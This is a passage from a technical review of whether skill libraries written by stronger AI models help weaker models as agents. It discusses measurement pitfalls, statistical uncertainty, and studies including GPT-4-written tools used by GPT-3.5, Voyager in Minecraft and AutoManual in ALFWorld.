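# Do skill libraries written by strong AI models make weaker models better agents?

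## What a skill library is and how its transfer is tested

A skill library is a collection of reusable procedures that an AI agent can use in its tasks. The procedures are stored outside the model as code or text, so one model can write them and another can use them without retraining. This could save developers money, because the most capable models cost the most to run and a cheaper model could repeatedly use a procedure that a capable model wrote once. Skills written by strong models often raise weaker models' scores, though some lower them. Few studies show that the gains come from the strength of the model that wrote the skills.

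### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. The model receives an observation, such as the list of files in a folder, reasons about it, takes an action, and then receives the next observation (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*).

A language model by itself produces only text, and a harness is the program that turns that text into actions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the layer that gives the model its tools, manages the files, runs scripts and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Because the harness also controls what text reaches the model, a comparison between two models is of little use unless both run in the same harness.

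A trajectory is the record of one run. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sequence of thoughts, tool calls and observations that the agent produces on the way to its final output. Authors create many skills by condensing trajectories into a procedure. Researchers also read trajectories to check whether an agent opened a skill at all, because the final score doesn't show this.

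### Three forms of skill

Zhou and colleagues define a skill as a reusable procedural artefact of limited scope, with a main instruction document, optional supporting files, and conditions for when it applies. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for when the procedure has finished, and distinguishes skills from tools, plans and episodic memories. A tool is a single operation, such as a web search. A plan serves only one task, and an episodic memory records what happened rather than how to act. In practice, these categories overlap. Some papers use the word "tool" for a function of several steps that a model writes for later reuse, and some systems store past runs, or scripts summarised from them, and retrieve them when a similar task arrives. This kind of store is called procedural memory.

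Suppose an agent has a folder of monthly sales workbooks and must total the sales by region. The skill for this could be callable code:

```python
def total_by_region(folder):
    frames = [pd.read_excel(f) for f in Path(folder).glob("*.xlsx")]
    return pd.concat(frames).groupby("region")["sales"].sum()
```

To call the function, the executor needs only its name and argument. The steps inside run the same way whichever model calls it. But if one workbook has the heading "Area" instead of "region", the function fails or leaves rows out, and the executor has to work out why.

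The same skill as a written workflow, or as a chapter in a longer manual, could read:

> Open each workbook and find the row with the column names, which is not always the first. Convert any sales figures stored as text into numbers. Add up all the sales figures by region. Before saving, check that the regional totals add up to the grand total.

This version still works when a heading is odd, as long as the executor follows it. But a weak model may skip the final check or make arithmetic mistakes.

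An instruction pack puts both into a folder:

```
region-totals/
    SKILL.md                     when to use this, and the steps
    scripts/total_by_region.py   the function above
    references/region_codes.md   which branch belongs to which region
```

Zhou and colleagues point out that combining text and code means somebody has to keep the text, the code and the links between them consistent, and test and maintain the code like any other software.

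### How an instruction pack reaches the model

Anthropic introduced this format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a pack is a folder with at least a SKILL.md file, which opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The rest of the file can contain anything.

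Packs load in stages. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed pack in the model's context window, the text the model can read at one time. This takes about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per pack. When a user asks for sales by region, the model compares the request with the descriptions. If one fits, it reads the body of that SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the list of region codes only if the task calls for it. Scripts use even fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that the model runs a script from the command line and only the output enters the context. A weak model can therefore benefit from a long script without reading it, even if it could not have written the script itself.

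Selection is the weak point. The harness decides which folders to scan and how to present the descriptions, but the model must pick a pack based on a few lines of text. According to *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the agent must recognise that some pack applies, prefer it to plausible distractors, and then follow it. A poor score with a library installed could come from a failure at any of these points. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) separates them by running the same tasks under several conditions. In one, the agent is told to load every relevant skill. In another, it decides for itself which skills to load. Harder conditions mix in irrelevant skills or have the agent search a collection of 34,000.

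### Author, source and executor

Up to three models can be involved in a result. The author model writes the skill, the source model produces the runs the skill is based on, and the executor model uses the skill on a new task. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents: one attempts the training tasks, another reads its failures and proposes a skill, and a third writes the skill folder. In the experiments, all three agents run on Claude Opus 4.5, so the skills are still self-written, meaning that the model that writes them later uses them.

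Strong authors and strong sources could help for different reasons. A strong author may explain a procedure more clearly. A strong source may have solved tasks that a weaker model fails, which gives the author a correct procedure to copy, but it may also have avoided the mistakes that a weaker executor needs to be warned about. A study has to change one role at a time to separate these effects. *SkillMentor* (2026) varies the executor whose runs shape the skills, then gives those skills to other executors. *Work2Skill* (2026) takes its experience from people working in graphical interfaces, so the models that write the skills are authors but not sources.

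The names of the roles vary by paper. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) uses the terms "creators" and "users", *WikiSkill* (2026) uses "source models" and "inference models", and *SkillCommit* (2026) uses "authors" and "frozen users", which are models that are not retrained.

### What each comparison isolates

The no-skill baseline is the executor's score on the same tasks, in the same harness, without any skill. Subtracting it from the score with a skill gives the whole effect of having the skill, which can include more than the effect of good advice. A skill lengthens the context, and Li and colleagues concede that this alone could account for some of the gain they measure. They recommend a control with random or irrelevant text of equal length. The baseline may also include part of what the skill would have contributed. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-management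 tasks, gives the example of a no-skill agent that can call the same solvers as the agent with skills. Dong and colleagues give each task a fixed set of tools that is the same in every condition.

Any model might do better once it has written a procedure down, so a skill that the weak model writes for itself serves as a control. The difference between the weak model's scores with its own skill and with the strong model's skill measures what the stronger author added, provided that both authors had the same experience to work from, the same instructions and the same budget. This control is hard to run cleanly. Li and colleagues have the agent write its skill packs in one session, with instructions not to solve the task, and then start a new session that receives only the packs. They caution that the resulting score still depends on more than the quality of the text, since the agent in the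 second session may, for example, never find some of the packs.

Human-written skills let researchers compare a model's writing with an expert's, which is a demanding standard. But Dong and colleagues observe that when researchers supply the right human-written skill for each task, a person has already decided which knowledge is relevant. The score is therefore closer to an upper bound than to what an agent would get from a library it had to search.

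Testing the strong model without a skill shows how well a user could do by paying for that model instead, and how much the weak model must improve to match it. Some studies also test the strong model with the skill, which shows whether the skill contains something even the strong model lacked or only spells out what that model does unprompted.

The cleanest way to combine these comparisons is a grid that pairs each skill writer with each executor. *Work2Skill* tests two models in both roles, and *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* does the same with three. This makes it possible to vary the writer or the executor while holding the other fixed. A study that gives a weak model skills written by a strong one, and compares the result only with no skill, fills a single cell of the grid. It can show that the skills help, but not that skills from a weaker writer would have helped less.

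### Why the test tasks must be new

A skill can contain the answer to a task instead of a method for solving it. If the author has seen the March workbook and writes in the skill that the northern region sold 41,200 units, the executor will pass a test on that workbook without adding anything up. To prevent this, Li and colleagues reject packs that contain task-specific file names, special constants or expected outputs, and require people to write the skills independently of the benchmark.

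For skills that models develop by trial and error, the safeguard is to split the tasks. Alzubi and colleagues use a training set to find failures, a validation set to choose among versions of the skill, and a held-out test set that is used for neither. Their proposing agent sees the correct answers to the training tasks, so testing on those tasks could reward a skill that merely contained the answers. The test set must also be separate from the validation set, because a version can score highest in validation partly by luck. Lan and colleagues produce several versions of a skill, keep the one that scores highest on 30 validation cases, and then measure it on others (200 in the spreadsheet benchmark). The winning version's validation score will tend to overstate how well it works, even if no answer has leaked.

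Applying a skill to a different benchmark is a harder test than applying it to unseen tasks from the same one, and success is better evidence that the method is general. Alzubi and colleagues test a search procedure this way, applying it unchanged to a different set of web questions.

### Three ways to state a gain

W₀ is the weak model's score without the skill, W₁ is its score with the skill, and S₀ is the strong model's score without the skill.

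- Percentage-point gain = W₁ − W₀
- Relative gain = (W₁ − W₀) / W₀
- Gap closure = (W₁ − W₀) / (S₀ − W₀)

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Two models try the same tasks with and without the same skill.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the skill | 20% | 60% |
| Score with the skill | 30% | 72% |
| Percentage-point gain | 10 | 12 |
| Relative gain | 50% | 20% |
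| Gap closure | 25% | – |

The weak model gains fewer points than the strong one but much more relative to its baseline, so a writer could use the same experiment to claim that skills favour weak models or strong ones. Relative gain is especially easy to inflate when the baseline is low, because a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 100%.

Li and colleagues, and later Dong and colleagues, also report a normalised gain, which divides the points gained by the largest gain possible from the baseline. With scores as fractions, this is (W₁ − W₀) / (1 − W₀). Here it is 12.5% for the weak model and 30% for the strong one, although the weak model has the larger relative gain.

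Gap closure can also mislead. In the example, the weak model closes a quarter of the original 40-point gap, but the models end up 42 points apart if both use the skill. The measure also becomes erratic when the models start close together. If the strong model had scored 24%, the original gap would have been 4 points, and the same 10-point gain would count as a gap closure of 250%.

### How much of a gain could be chance

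A success rate on a limited number of tasks is an estimate. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 30% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points on a test of 70 tasks and 3.2 points on a test of 200. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 19% to 41% with 70 tasks and from 24% to 36% with 200.

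A gain is the difference between two such estimates, so it includes the error in both. If the weak model's scores of 20% and 30% came from separate sets of 70 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.3 points, and the 10-point gain would be hard to distinguish from no gain. With 200 tasks in each set, the standard error would fall to 4.3 points, and the gain could be distinguished from zero, though not by much. The problem is worse with small validation sets, such as the 17 examples Alzubi and colleagues use to choose among skills for their document benchmark, where a single question moves the score by almost 6 points.

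Most of these studies measure the gain more precisely than the simple formula suggests, because they run the same tasks with and without the skill. The precision then depends on how many tasks change their result. Suppose that, of 200 tasks, the skill turns 30 failures into passes and 10 passes into failures. The gain is again 10 points, but its standard error is about 3.1 points, because tasks with the same result both times add no noise.

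Running the same task several times reduces uncertainty less than running the same number of different tasks, because attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Li and colleagues run each of 87 tasks three times, for 261 runs in each condition. Dong and colleagues account for this problem by resampling whole tasks to estimate uncertainty. They draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recompute the gain. They do this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method needs a fair number of tasks, and their benchmark so far has four.

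## Python tools written by GPT-4 and used by GPT-3.5

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct test of a weak model using skills written by a strong one. GPT-4 wrote Python functions for six kinds of puzzle, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used them. Both are OpenAI models that are now several generations old. At the time, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The functions, which the paper calls tools, are skills in the form of code.

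### How GPT-4 makes a tool

GPT-4 first reads three solved examples of a task and writes a general function that solves them. If the function crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.

GPT-4 then verifies the function on three more examples. For each one, it writes a unit test, a short piece of code that turns the question into arguments, calls the function and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, GPT-4 may rewrite the test but not the function, so it can't repair a wrong algorithm at this stage. Cai and colleagues saw the model writing the function correct its mistakes in response to error messages in only 2 of 60 trials. In practice, verification filters out bad functions and produces examples for the executor.

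Finally, GPT-4 wraps the tool by combining the function and the verified examples into a single prompt for GPT-3.5. Each example shows how to turn a question into a function call. For each new question, GPT-3.5 runs only once and writes a function call that follows the examples. Python executes the call, and if the question is multiple choice, a last line of code converts the result to an option letter.

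### One puzzle from question to answer

In the logical deduction task, a few clues determine the order of five objects. One of the wrapped examples has five books on a shelf: white, green, brown, gray and orange. The gray book is to the right of the orange one, the green book is second from the right, and the brown book is somewhere between the white and the orange. The question is which book is third from the left.

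GPT-4's function for this task, slightly condensed, is a search over all orderings:

```python
def find_order(objects, constraints):
    for order in permutations(objects):
        if all(check(order) for check in constraints):
            return order
```

Five objects have 5! = 120 orderings. Each constraint is a test that an ordering passes or fails, and the function returns the first ordering that passes them all. The function doesn't refer to books, so it works equally well for runners in a race or birds on a branch.

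The executor only has to write the arguments:

```python
books = ["white", "green", "brown", "gray", "orange"]
clues = [
    lambda o: o.index("orange") < o.index("gray"),
    lambda o: o.index("green") == 3,      # positions count from 0
    lambda o: o.index("white") < o.index("brown"),
    lambda o: o.index("brown") < o.index("orange"),
]
find_order(books, clues)
```

The function returns white, brown, orange, green, gray, so the answer is the orange book. GPT-3.5 translates the clues one at a time and never has to combine them.

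The search can't miss a valid ordering, so when GPT-3.5 gets a puzzle wrong, it must have either mistranslated the puzzle, for example by turning "left of" into "right of", or chosen the wrong option at the end.

### Results on the six tasks

Five of the tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and Cai and colleagues built the scheduling task themselves. Each task has 240 test items, separate from the six examples that GPT-4 saw. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

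| Task | What the function does | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | Gain (points) | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Tries every ordering | 66.4 | 79.7 | 13.3 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Carries out each swap in turn | 61.6 | 99.6 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets (Dyck language) | Keeps a stack of open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
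| Word sorting | Sorts the list | 59.2 | 98.3 | 39.1 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Chinese remainder theorem | Tries every number up to a limit | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | Finds where two calendars overlap | 18.9 | 100.0 | 81.1 | 55.6 | 100.0 |

With the tools, GPT-3.5's average score rises from 37.8% to 95.0% and GPT-4's rises from 66.5% to 95.5%, so the gap between them almost disappears. Compared with GPT-4 without tools, GPT-3.5 with tools closes 59% of the original gap on logical deduction and 99% on shuffled objects. It closes more than 100% on brackets, sorting and scheduling, where it beats GPT-4 without tools. This percentage is undefined for the remainder problems because both models score zero without tools.

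The gains are too large to be chance. Even the smallest, on logical deduction, is more than three standard errors. GPT-4's small loss on the same task is within the noise, and so is GPT-3.5's 4.7-point lead over GPT-4 when both use the bracket tool. Still, GPT-4's failures with the tool have a clear cause. It sometimes closed a few brackets itself while writing the function's argument, so the function worked on the wrong input.

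The baselines make the tools look somewhat better than they are. For the first four tasks, the models without tools saw examples with step-by-step reasoning written by people. For the remainder and scheduling tasks, which show the two largest gains, the examples had no worked reasoning. Without those two tasks, the average gain for GPT-3.5 is 40.6 points. The baseline models also had to answer without running code, so the comparison combines the benefit of GPT-4's program with that of a Python interpreter. Cai and colleagues don't report how GPT-3.5 does when it writes and runs its own code for each question.

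The saving in cost is easier to establish. Suppose writing a tool takes ten GPT-4 calls, each costing as much as 15 GPT-3.5 calls. Writing the tool then costs as much as 150 GPT-3.5 calls, and using it adds one call per item. Using GPT-4 throughout costs as much as 15 GPT-3.5 calls per item, so the tool is cheaper overall from the eleventh item onward. This ignores the longer prompt needed to include the function and its examples, which moves the break-even point, but the tool still becomes cheaper with enough items.

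### Changing the author and the executor

To test how strong a model must be to write the tools, Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 five attempts each at writing a tool for every task. An attempt succeeded if the function passed verification. Both models succeeded every time on brackets, sorting and remainders. On the other three tasks, GPT-3.5 failed every time, while GPT-4 succeeded three times on logical deduction, four times on shuffled objects and three times on scheduling. Five attempts per task is a small sample, but GPT-4's 10 successes in 15 attempts across these three tasks, compared with none for GPT-3.5, is a clear difference. GPT-3.5's functions mostly failed because they fitted only the examples it had seen.

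So a strong model had to write the tool for half the tasks. For the other half, including remainders (a 100-point gain) and brackets (a 71.8-point gain), GPT-3.5 could write a function that passed the same checks. However, the experiment measures how often GPT-3.5 produces a valid tool, not how well it scores with that tool, so the self-written control is still missing.

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, measured such scores when they applied the method to much smaller models. The model using the tools (the executor) had 350 million parameters, and the two models writing them had 4 billion and 30 billion. On ten types of puzzle, the executor scored 11.6% without tools, 23.4% with the smaller model's tools and 41.5% with the larger model's. On thirteen other types, the smaller model's tools raised the executor's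 score from 14.2% to 36.8%, while the larger model's lowered it to 10.4%. Tam and colleagues also trained the 4-billion model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for tools that led to correct answers. On the first ten types, which it had not trained on, its tools then raised the executor's score to 42.9%, about the same as with the larger model's tools, so size was evidently not all that mattered. *ToolSmith* (2026) found a more consistent pattern in searches that combine text and images, where tools from stronger models helped every executor and helped the weakest most.

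The executor matters too. Cai and colleagues gave the same GPT-4 tools to several older OpenAI models. Three of them appear here next to GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the prices at the time:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-002 | davinci | ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 79.7 | 58.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 99.6 | 100.0 | 62.1 | 5.2 |
| Closing brackets | 92.2 | 35.8 | 16.4 | 9.9 |
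| Word sorting | 98.3 | 60.8 | 26.6 | 0.9 |
| Chinese remainder theorem | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 66.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| Price per 1,000 tokens | $0.002 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.0004 |

The table has no scores for these older models without tools, so it can't show how much the tools helped them. It does show that a model can fail even with a correct function. Ada, the weakest, solves two thirds of the remainder problems, where it only has to copy a few numbers into the right places in the function call. It fails almost completely when it has to turn sentences into code or reproduce a long list of words. Among the older models, versions without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) often did better than tuned ones. Cai and colleagues suspect that the tuning made the models worse at picking up a pattern from examples.

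### Why the gains are so large

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had already shown part of why such tools help. In its method, a model reads a problem and writes a short program, and Python works out the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0% this way and 65.6% by reasoning in words. When Codex had to predict its program's output instead of having Python run it, the score dropped to 23.2%, so writing the steps as code was of little use unless Python carried them out.

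The difference became clearer when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The share of problems solved by reasoning in words fell to 23.1%, while programs still solved 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the model reasoned in nearly the same way with small and large numbers, so the errors came from the arithmetic and not from the plan, which was sound.

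But this method only helps a model that can program. With text-davinci-001, which was poor at code, reasoning in words worked better. A tool written by a stronger model removes most of this obstacle. GPT-4 supplies the algorithm and Python runs it without slips, so GPT-3.5 only has to read the question and fill in the arguments. One of the remainder problems asks for a number of durians, up to 1,188,877, that leaves remainders of 17, 42 and 260 when divided by 41, 107 and 271 respectively. GPT-4's function tries the numbers one after another, which neither model could do in words, and GPT-3.5 can call it by copying in the seven numbers from the problem.

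A control on two of the tasks supports this explanation. Cai and colleagues kept GPT-4 as author and GPT-3.5 as executor, but replaced the function with reasoning that GPT-4 had written in words. On logical deduction, GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% with GPT-4's reasoning, 66.4% with reasoning written by people and 79.7% with the tool. On shuffled objects, the corresponding scores were 63.2%, 61.6% and 99.6%. GPT-4 was little or no help as an author when GPT-3.5 had to do the steps itself. This is weaker evidence against written skills in general, because GPT-4 supplied solutions to particular puzzles, not a general procedure with warnings and checks.

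If code helps by doing what the executor can't, it should help less as executors improve. *TIDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with tools, found weak or even negative gains on maths problems. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) tried to make a logic task harder by using much longer true-or-false expressions, but their test model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. A model that writes such code unprompted already has much of what GPT-3.5 got from GPT-4.

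### Puzzles that take a single call

The tasks suit this approach unusually well. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of tool use by language models, points out that all the examples of a task need the same tool, which limits how difficult they can be. The scheduling items, for instance, all come from one template with two people, free periods in half-hour steps between 8:00 and 18:00, and a meeting of 30, 60 or 90 minutes. Six examples show GPT-4 nearly everything that will vary, and no item contains a surprise like the unexpected heading in the sales workbook.

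Gains are mostly smaller where the problems are more varied. The survey lists a gain of 29.1 points for this method, which matches GPT-4's average gain from its own tools over the six tasks. For three other systems in which models write tools, it lists gains of 4.5 to 21.0 points on maths problems and 0 to 17.2 on questions about tables. The systems have different baselines, so the comparison is rough.

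A small change to a puzzle can make a tool useless. Four of the six tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, on which the best models scored above 90%. Kazemi and colleagues replaced all of the benchmark's tasks with harder ones, and their word-sorting task includes an alphabet with p and r swapped. GPT-4's sorting tool only calls Python's standard sort function, so it would get that order wrong.

In the main experiment GPT-3.5 also received the right tool for every question, so the scores don't measure its ability to select tools. Cai and colleagues tested this separately by asking GPT-3.5 to match questions from a mixture of tasks to the available tools. It chose correctly 95% of the time, and when some questions needed a tool that didn't exist yet, it made the right decision 96% of the time. But there were only a handful of tools, for tasks as different as bracket puzzles and meeting requests,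 and choosing among them is much easier than searching a large library.

The most important limit is that the executor acts only once, reading a complete question and writing one call. An agent on a website or in a folder of files has to act on what it finds, notice when a step has failed and decide what to do next. A function that solves one step may not help with the others. In web tasks, *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that tools written by models mainly help executors that are clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. Cai and colleagues regretted the lack of good datasets of recurring everyday requests in people's own words, such as arranging meetings or booking flights by email.

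## Game and household agents: code libraries, manuals and procedural memory

An agent in a game or a simulated house takes dozens of actions per task, while the puzzles required only a single function call. Its skills can be programs, written rules or records of earlier runs. Researchers built several of these agents between 2023 and 2025, but only some of their experiments gave a strong model's skills to a weaker model.

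### How Voyager writes, checks and stores skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *VOYAGER*, an agent that plays Minecraft, an open-world game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The agent doesn't see the screen. GPT-4 controls the character by writing JavaScript functions and proposes the next task based on what the character owns and has already done.

For each task, GPT-4 receives the basic commands, the state of the game and up to five relevant functions from the library, and writes a new function. This one, slightly condensed, makes a stone shovel:

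```javascript
async function craftStoneShovel(bot) {
    // first mine cobblestone and place a crafting table if needed
    if (count("stick") < 2) {
        if (count("planks") < 2) {
            await mineBlock(bot, "acacia_log", 1);
            await craftItem(bot, "acacia_planks", 1);
        }
        await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
    }
    await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
}
```

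An earlier version tried to make sticks without enough planks. The game returned a message that two more planks were needed, and GPT-4 added the step that fetches wood. Program errors go back to GPT-4 in the same way.

A second GPT-4 instance then checks the state of the game to decide whether the character has completed the task. If not, it suggests a correction and GPT-4 tries again. After four rounds without success, Voyager moves on to another task. This check relies on a model's judgement, unlike the unit tests with known answers that Cai and colleagues used for puzzles, and it sometimes goes wrong. In one case, it didn't recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. Even so, Voyager found 73% fewer distinct items without the check.

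Voyager adds each function that passes to the library, with a short description written by the cheaper GPT-3.5. An embedding model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion, and Voyager retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match the suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. New functions can call old ones, so later skills can reuse the code for basic steps such as chopping wood.

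Voyager's skill library made little difference at first. The agent made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds of prompting with the library and 7 without it. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one run out of three.

### The same library in a weaker harness

To test whether the skills would work elsewhere, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, started a new world and set four tasks the agent hadn't seen. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. Each system had three attempts per task and up to 50 rounds of prompting per attempt. The table shows how many attempts succeeded, with the average number of rounds those attempts took in brackets.

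| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with library | Voyager without library | Voyager with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 | 1 (39) | 2 (36) | 3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0 | 1 (30) | 3 (30) | 3 (18) |
| Lava bucket | 0 | 0 | 3 (27) | 3 (21) |
| Compass | 0 | 2 (30) | 3 (26) | 3 (18) |
| Total out of 12 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 12 |

In the AutoGPT columns, the library moved to a weaker harness rather than a weaker model, so the results don't show whether a strong model's skills help a weak one. GPT-4 split the tasks into subgoals in both systems, and there is no mention of a weaker model in AutoGPT in the paper's main text. On its own, AutoGPT lacked Voyager's way of proposing tasks, its check for success and its library.

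The evidence for even this kind of transfer is weak. If the library made no difference, all four of AutoGPT's successes would still occur in the runs with the library about 5% of the time. The harness also mattered more than the library, since Voyager succeeded 11 times without stored skills and AutoGPT only 4 times with them. Within Voyager, the library mostly saved time.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the writer of the code. GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many distinct items as GPT-3.5. However, GPT-3.5 was building and using its own library, so the author and the executor changed together. The comparisons don't include GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's finished library, which would test transfer. That would also be a harder test than the puzzles, because an agent in Voyager has to write new code around the stored functions.

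### Smaller models in Minecraft

Later work confirms that Voyager's harness is difficult for a model to use. In *MindForge*, Lică, Colle and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 with Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3.1-8B, three open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The task was to collect a single block of dirt or wood. GPT-4 succeeded every time, while the open models struggled, partly because of false beliefs about the game and partly because of faulty code.

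A ready-made library can remove most of the coding. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Odyssey*, gave models as small as 8 billion parameters a library of 40 basic functions and 183 more complex ones built from them. The model plans a series of subgoals. For each subgoal, the harness finds functions with similar descriptions and the model picks one by name. The functions handle their own prerequisites. The one for mining a diamond, for example, first checks for an iron pickaxe and calls the function that makes one if the character has none. The library's functions obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 trials. Without the library, the 8-billion-parameter model could hardly write any code that ran.

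The skill library in Odyssey doesn't seem to be a strong model's work, so the paper probably isn't the missing test. Liu and colleagues took 18 of the basic functions from Voyager and implemented the others themselves, and when they describe the library they don't mention using a stronger model to write the complex ones. They also fine-tuned some of the small models on 390,000 Minecraft questions and answers, which GPT-3.5 helped to generate. Odyssey shows that a small model can use a good library, but not that a larger model can write one for it.

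Success still depends heavily on the executor. Liu and colleagues tested five models in the same harness on eight farming and gathering tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. Out of 40 attempts, GPT-4o succeeded in 36, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model in 31 and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model in 24. Two other small models, Qwen2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, succeeded in 11 and 5. The functions did the detailed work in every case, so the differences must come mostly from planning and from choosing the right function. Cooking meat, for example, requires the agent to find and kill an animal first. GPT-4o completed the cooking task in three of five attempts, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model in one, and Qwen2-7B and Baichuan2-7B in none.

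In MindForge, when an agent with a small model fails, it asks an agent with GPT-4 for advice through the game's chat and stores what it learns for later. With this help, agents with open-weight models reached three times as many milestones in the game's progression of tools as agents with the same kind of model in Voyager, and collected 2.3 times as many distinct items. But GPT-4 can respond to mistakes the small model has just made, whereas whoever writes a skill library has to anticipate them, so this result is only weak evidence of how well a library would work.

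### A manual for household tasks

More direct evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a house. Later studies also use it to test tuned skill files. The agent reads a description of what is in front of it and gives commands to go somewhere, open a cabinet or pick something up. There are six types of task. The agent may have to put an object somewhere, clean, heat or cool it first, move two objects, or examine one under a lamp. The usual test has 134 tasks that are not in the training set.

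In *AutoManual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo write a manual for this environment and then tested GPT-3.5-turbo with it. GPT-4-turbo works in several roles, including planner and builder. The planner attempts a training task by writing short blocks of Python and reading the result of each. The builder then reads the planner's trajectory and updates a list of up to 12 rules. If something went wrong, the builder must first decide whether the rules were at fault or the planner failed to follow them, so that it doesn't rewrite a good rule because of the planner's mistake. The planner then tries the updated rules on the next task.

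One rule in the finished manual is to include unlikely places in a search. It came from a run in which the agent found a bar of soap on the toilet. Another rule is that the agent can hold only one object at a time. Each rule comes with an example, sometimes a piece of code. After 36 training tasks, GPT-4-turbo sorts the rules by topic and writes a short introduction to each group. The whole process cost about $14.

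The manual worked better when the builder tried out the rules while writing them. GPT-4-turbo scored 97.4% with this normal version and 90.7% with a manual written from a finished collection of runs.

The system also saves successful programs and notes on failures, and retrieves the most relevant one for each new task. Chen and colleagues tested this library on its own, so we can see what the rules add. The scores are percentages of successful tasks. MiniWoB++ is a set of small simulated web pages with tasks such as forwarding an email. In nine of its task types, the page gives the agent feedback.

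| Benchmark | GPT-3.5, library only | GPT-3.5, library and manual | Gain (points) | GPT-4, library only | GPT-4, library and manual | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 66.5 | 86.2 | 19.7 | 88.1 | 97.4 | 9.3 |
| MiniWoB++, nine types with feedback | 63.6 | 82.2 | 18.6 | 80.2 | 94.5 | 14.3 |
| MiniWoB++, all 53 types | 87.0 | 92.7 | 5.7 | 94.4 | 98.3 | 3.9 |

GPT-3.5 gains more points than GPT-4 on all three, though GPT-4 has less room to improve. The 19.7-point gain on ALFWorld, measured over 134 tasks, is nearly four standard errors. That gain probably understates the benefit of GPT-4's help, because GPT-4-turbo played every role during the building stage and so presumably wrote the library too. There is no score for GPT-3.5 in this harness with neither the library nor the manual, so its gap closure can't be calculated. GPT-4-turbo scored 77.6% with neither, less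 than GPT-3.5 scored with both.

Most of the gain on ALFWorld comes from two types of task. With the manual, GPT-3.5 went from 37.0% to 100% on examining objects under a lamp and from 27.5% to 66.7% on moving two objects. A saved program repeats what worked once, so if both objects were in the same place that time, it fails when they are in different places. The manual has a rule that covers both situations. On the cleaning tasks, the score fell from 88.2% to 79.6%, but with only about 20 tasks per type this could be chance. On MiniWoB++, half of the 18.6-point gain came from one number-guessing game, where GPT-3.5 rose from 11.1% to 94.4%.

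The way the manual is written affects both models' performance. Removing the examples attached to the rules raised GPT-3.5's failure rate on ALFWorld from 13.8% to 23.2% of tasks and GPT-4's from 2.6% to 7.3%. GPT-3.5's score fell further, by 9.4 points against 4.7, but GPT-4's failure rate nearly tripled while GPT-3.5's rose by about two thirds. Whether the weaker model needs examples more therefore depends on whether one counts points lost or the relative increase in failures.

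### Hand-made help and self-written manuals

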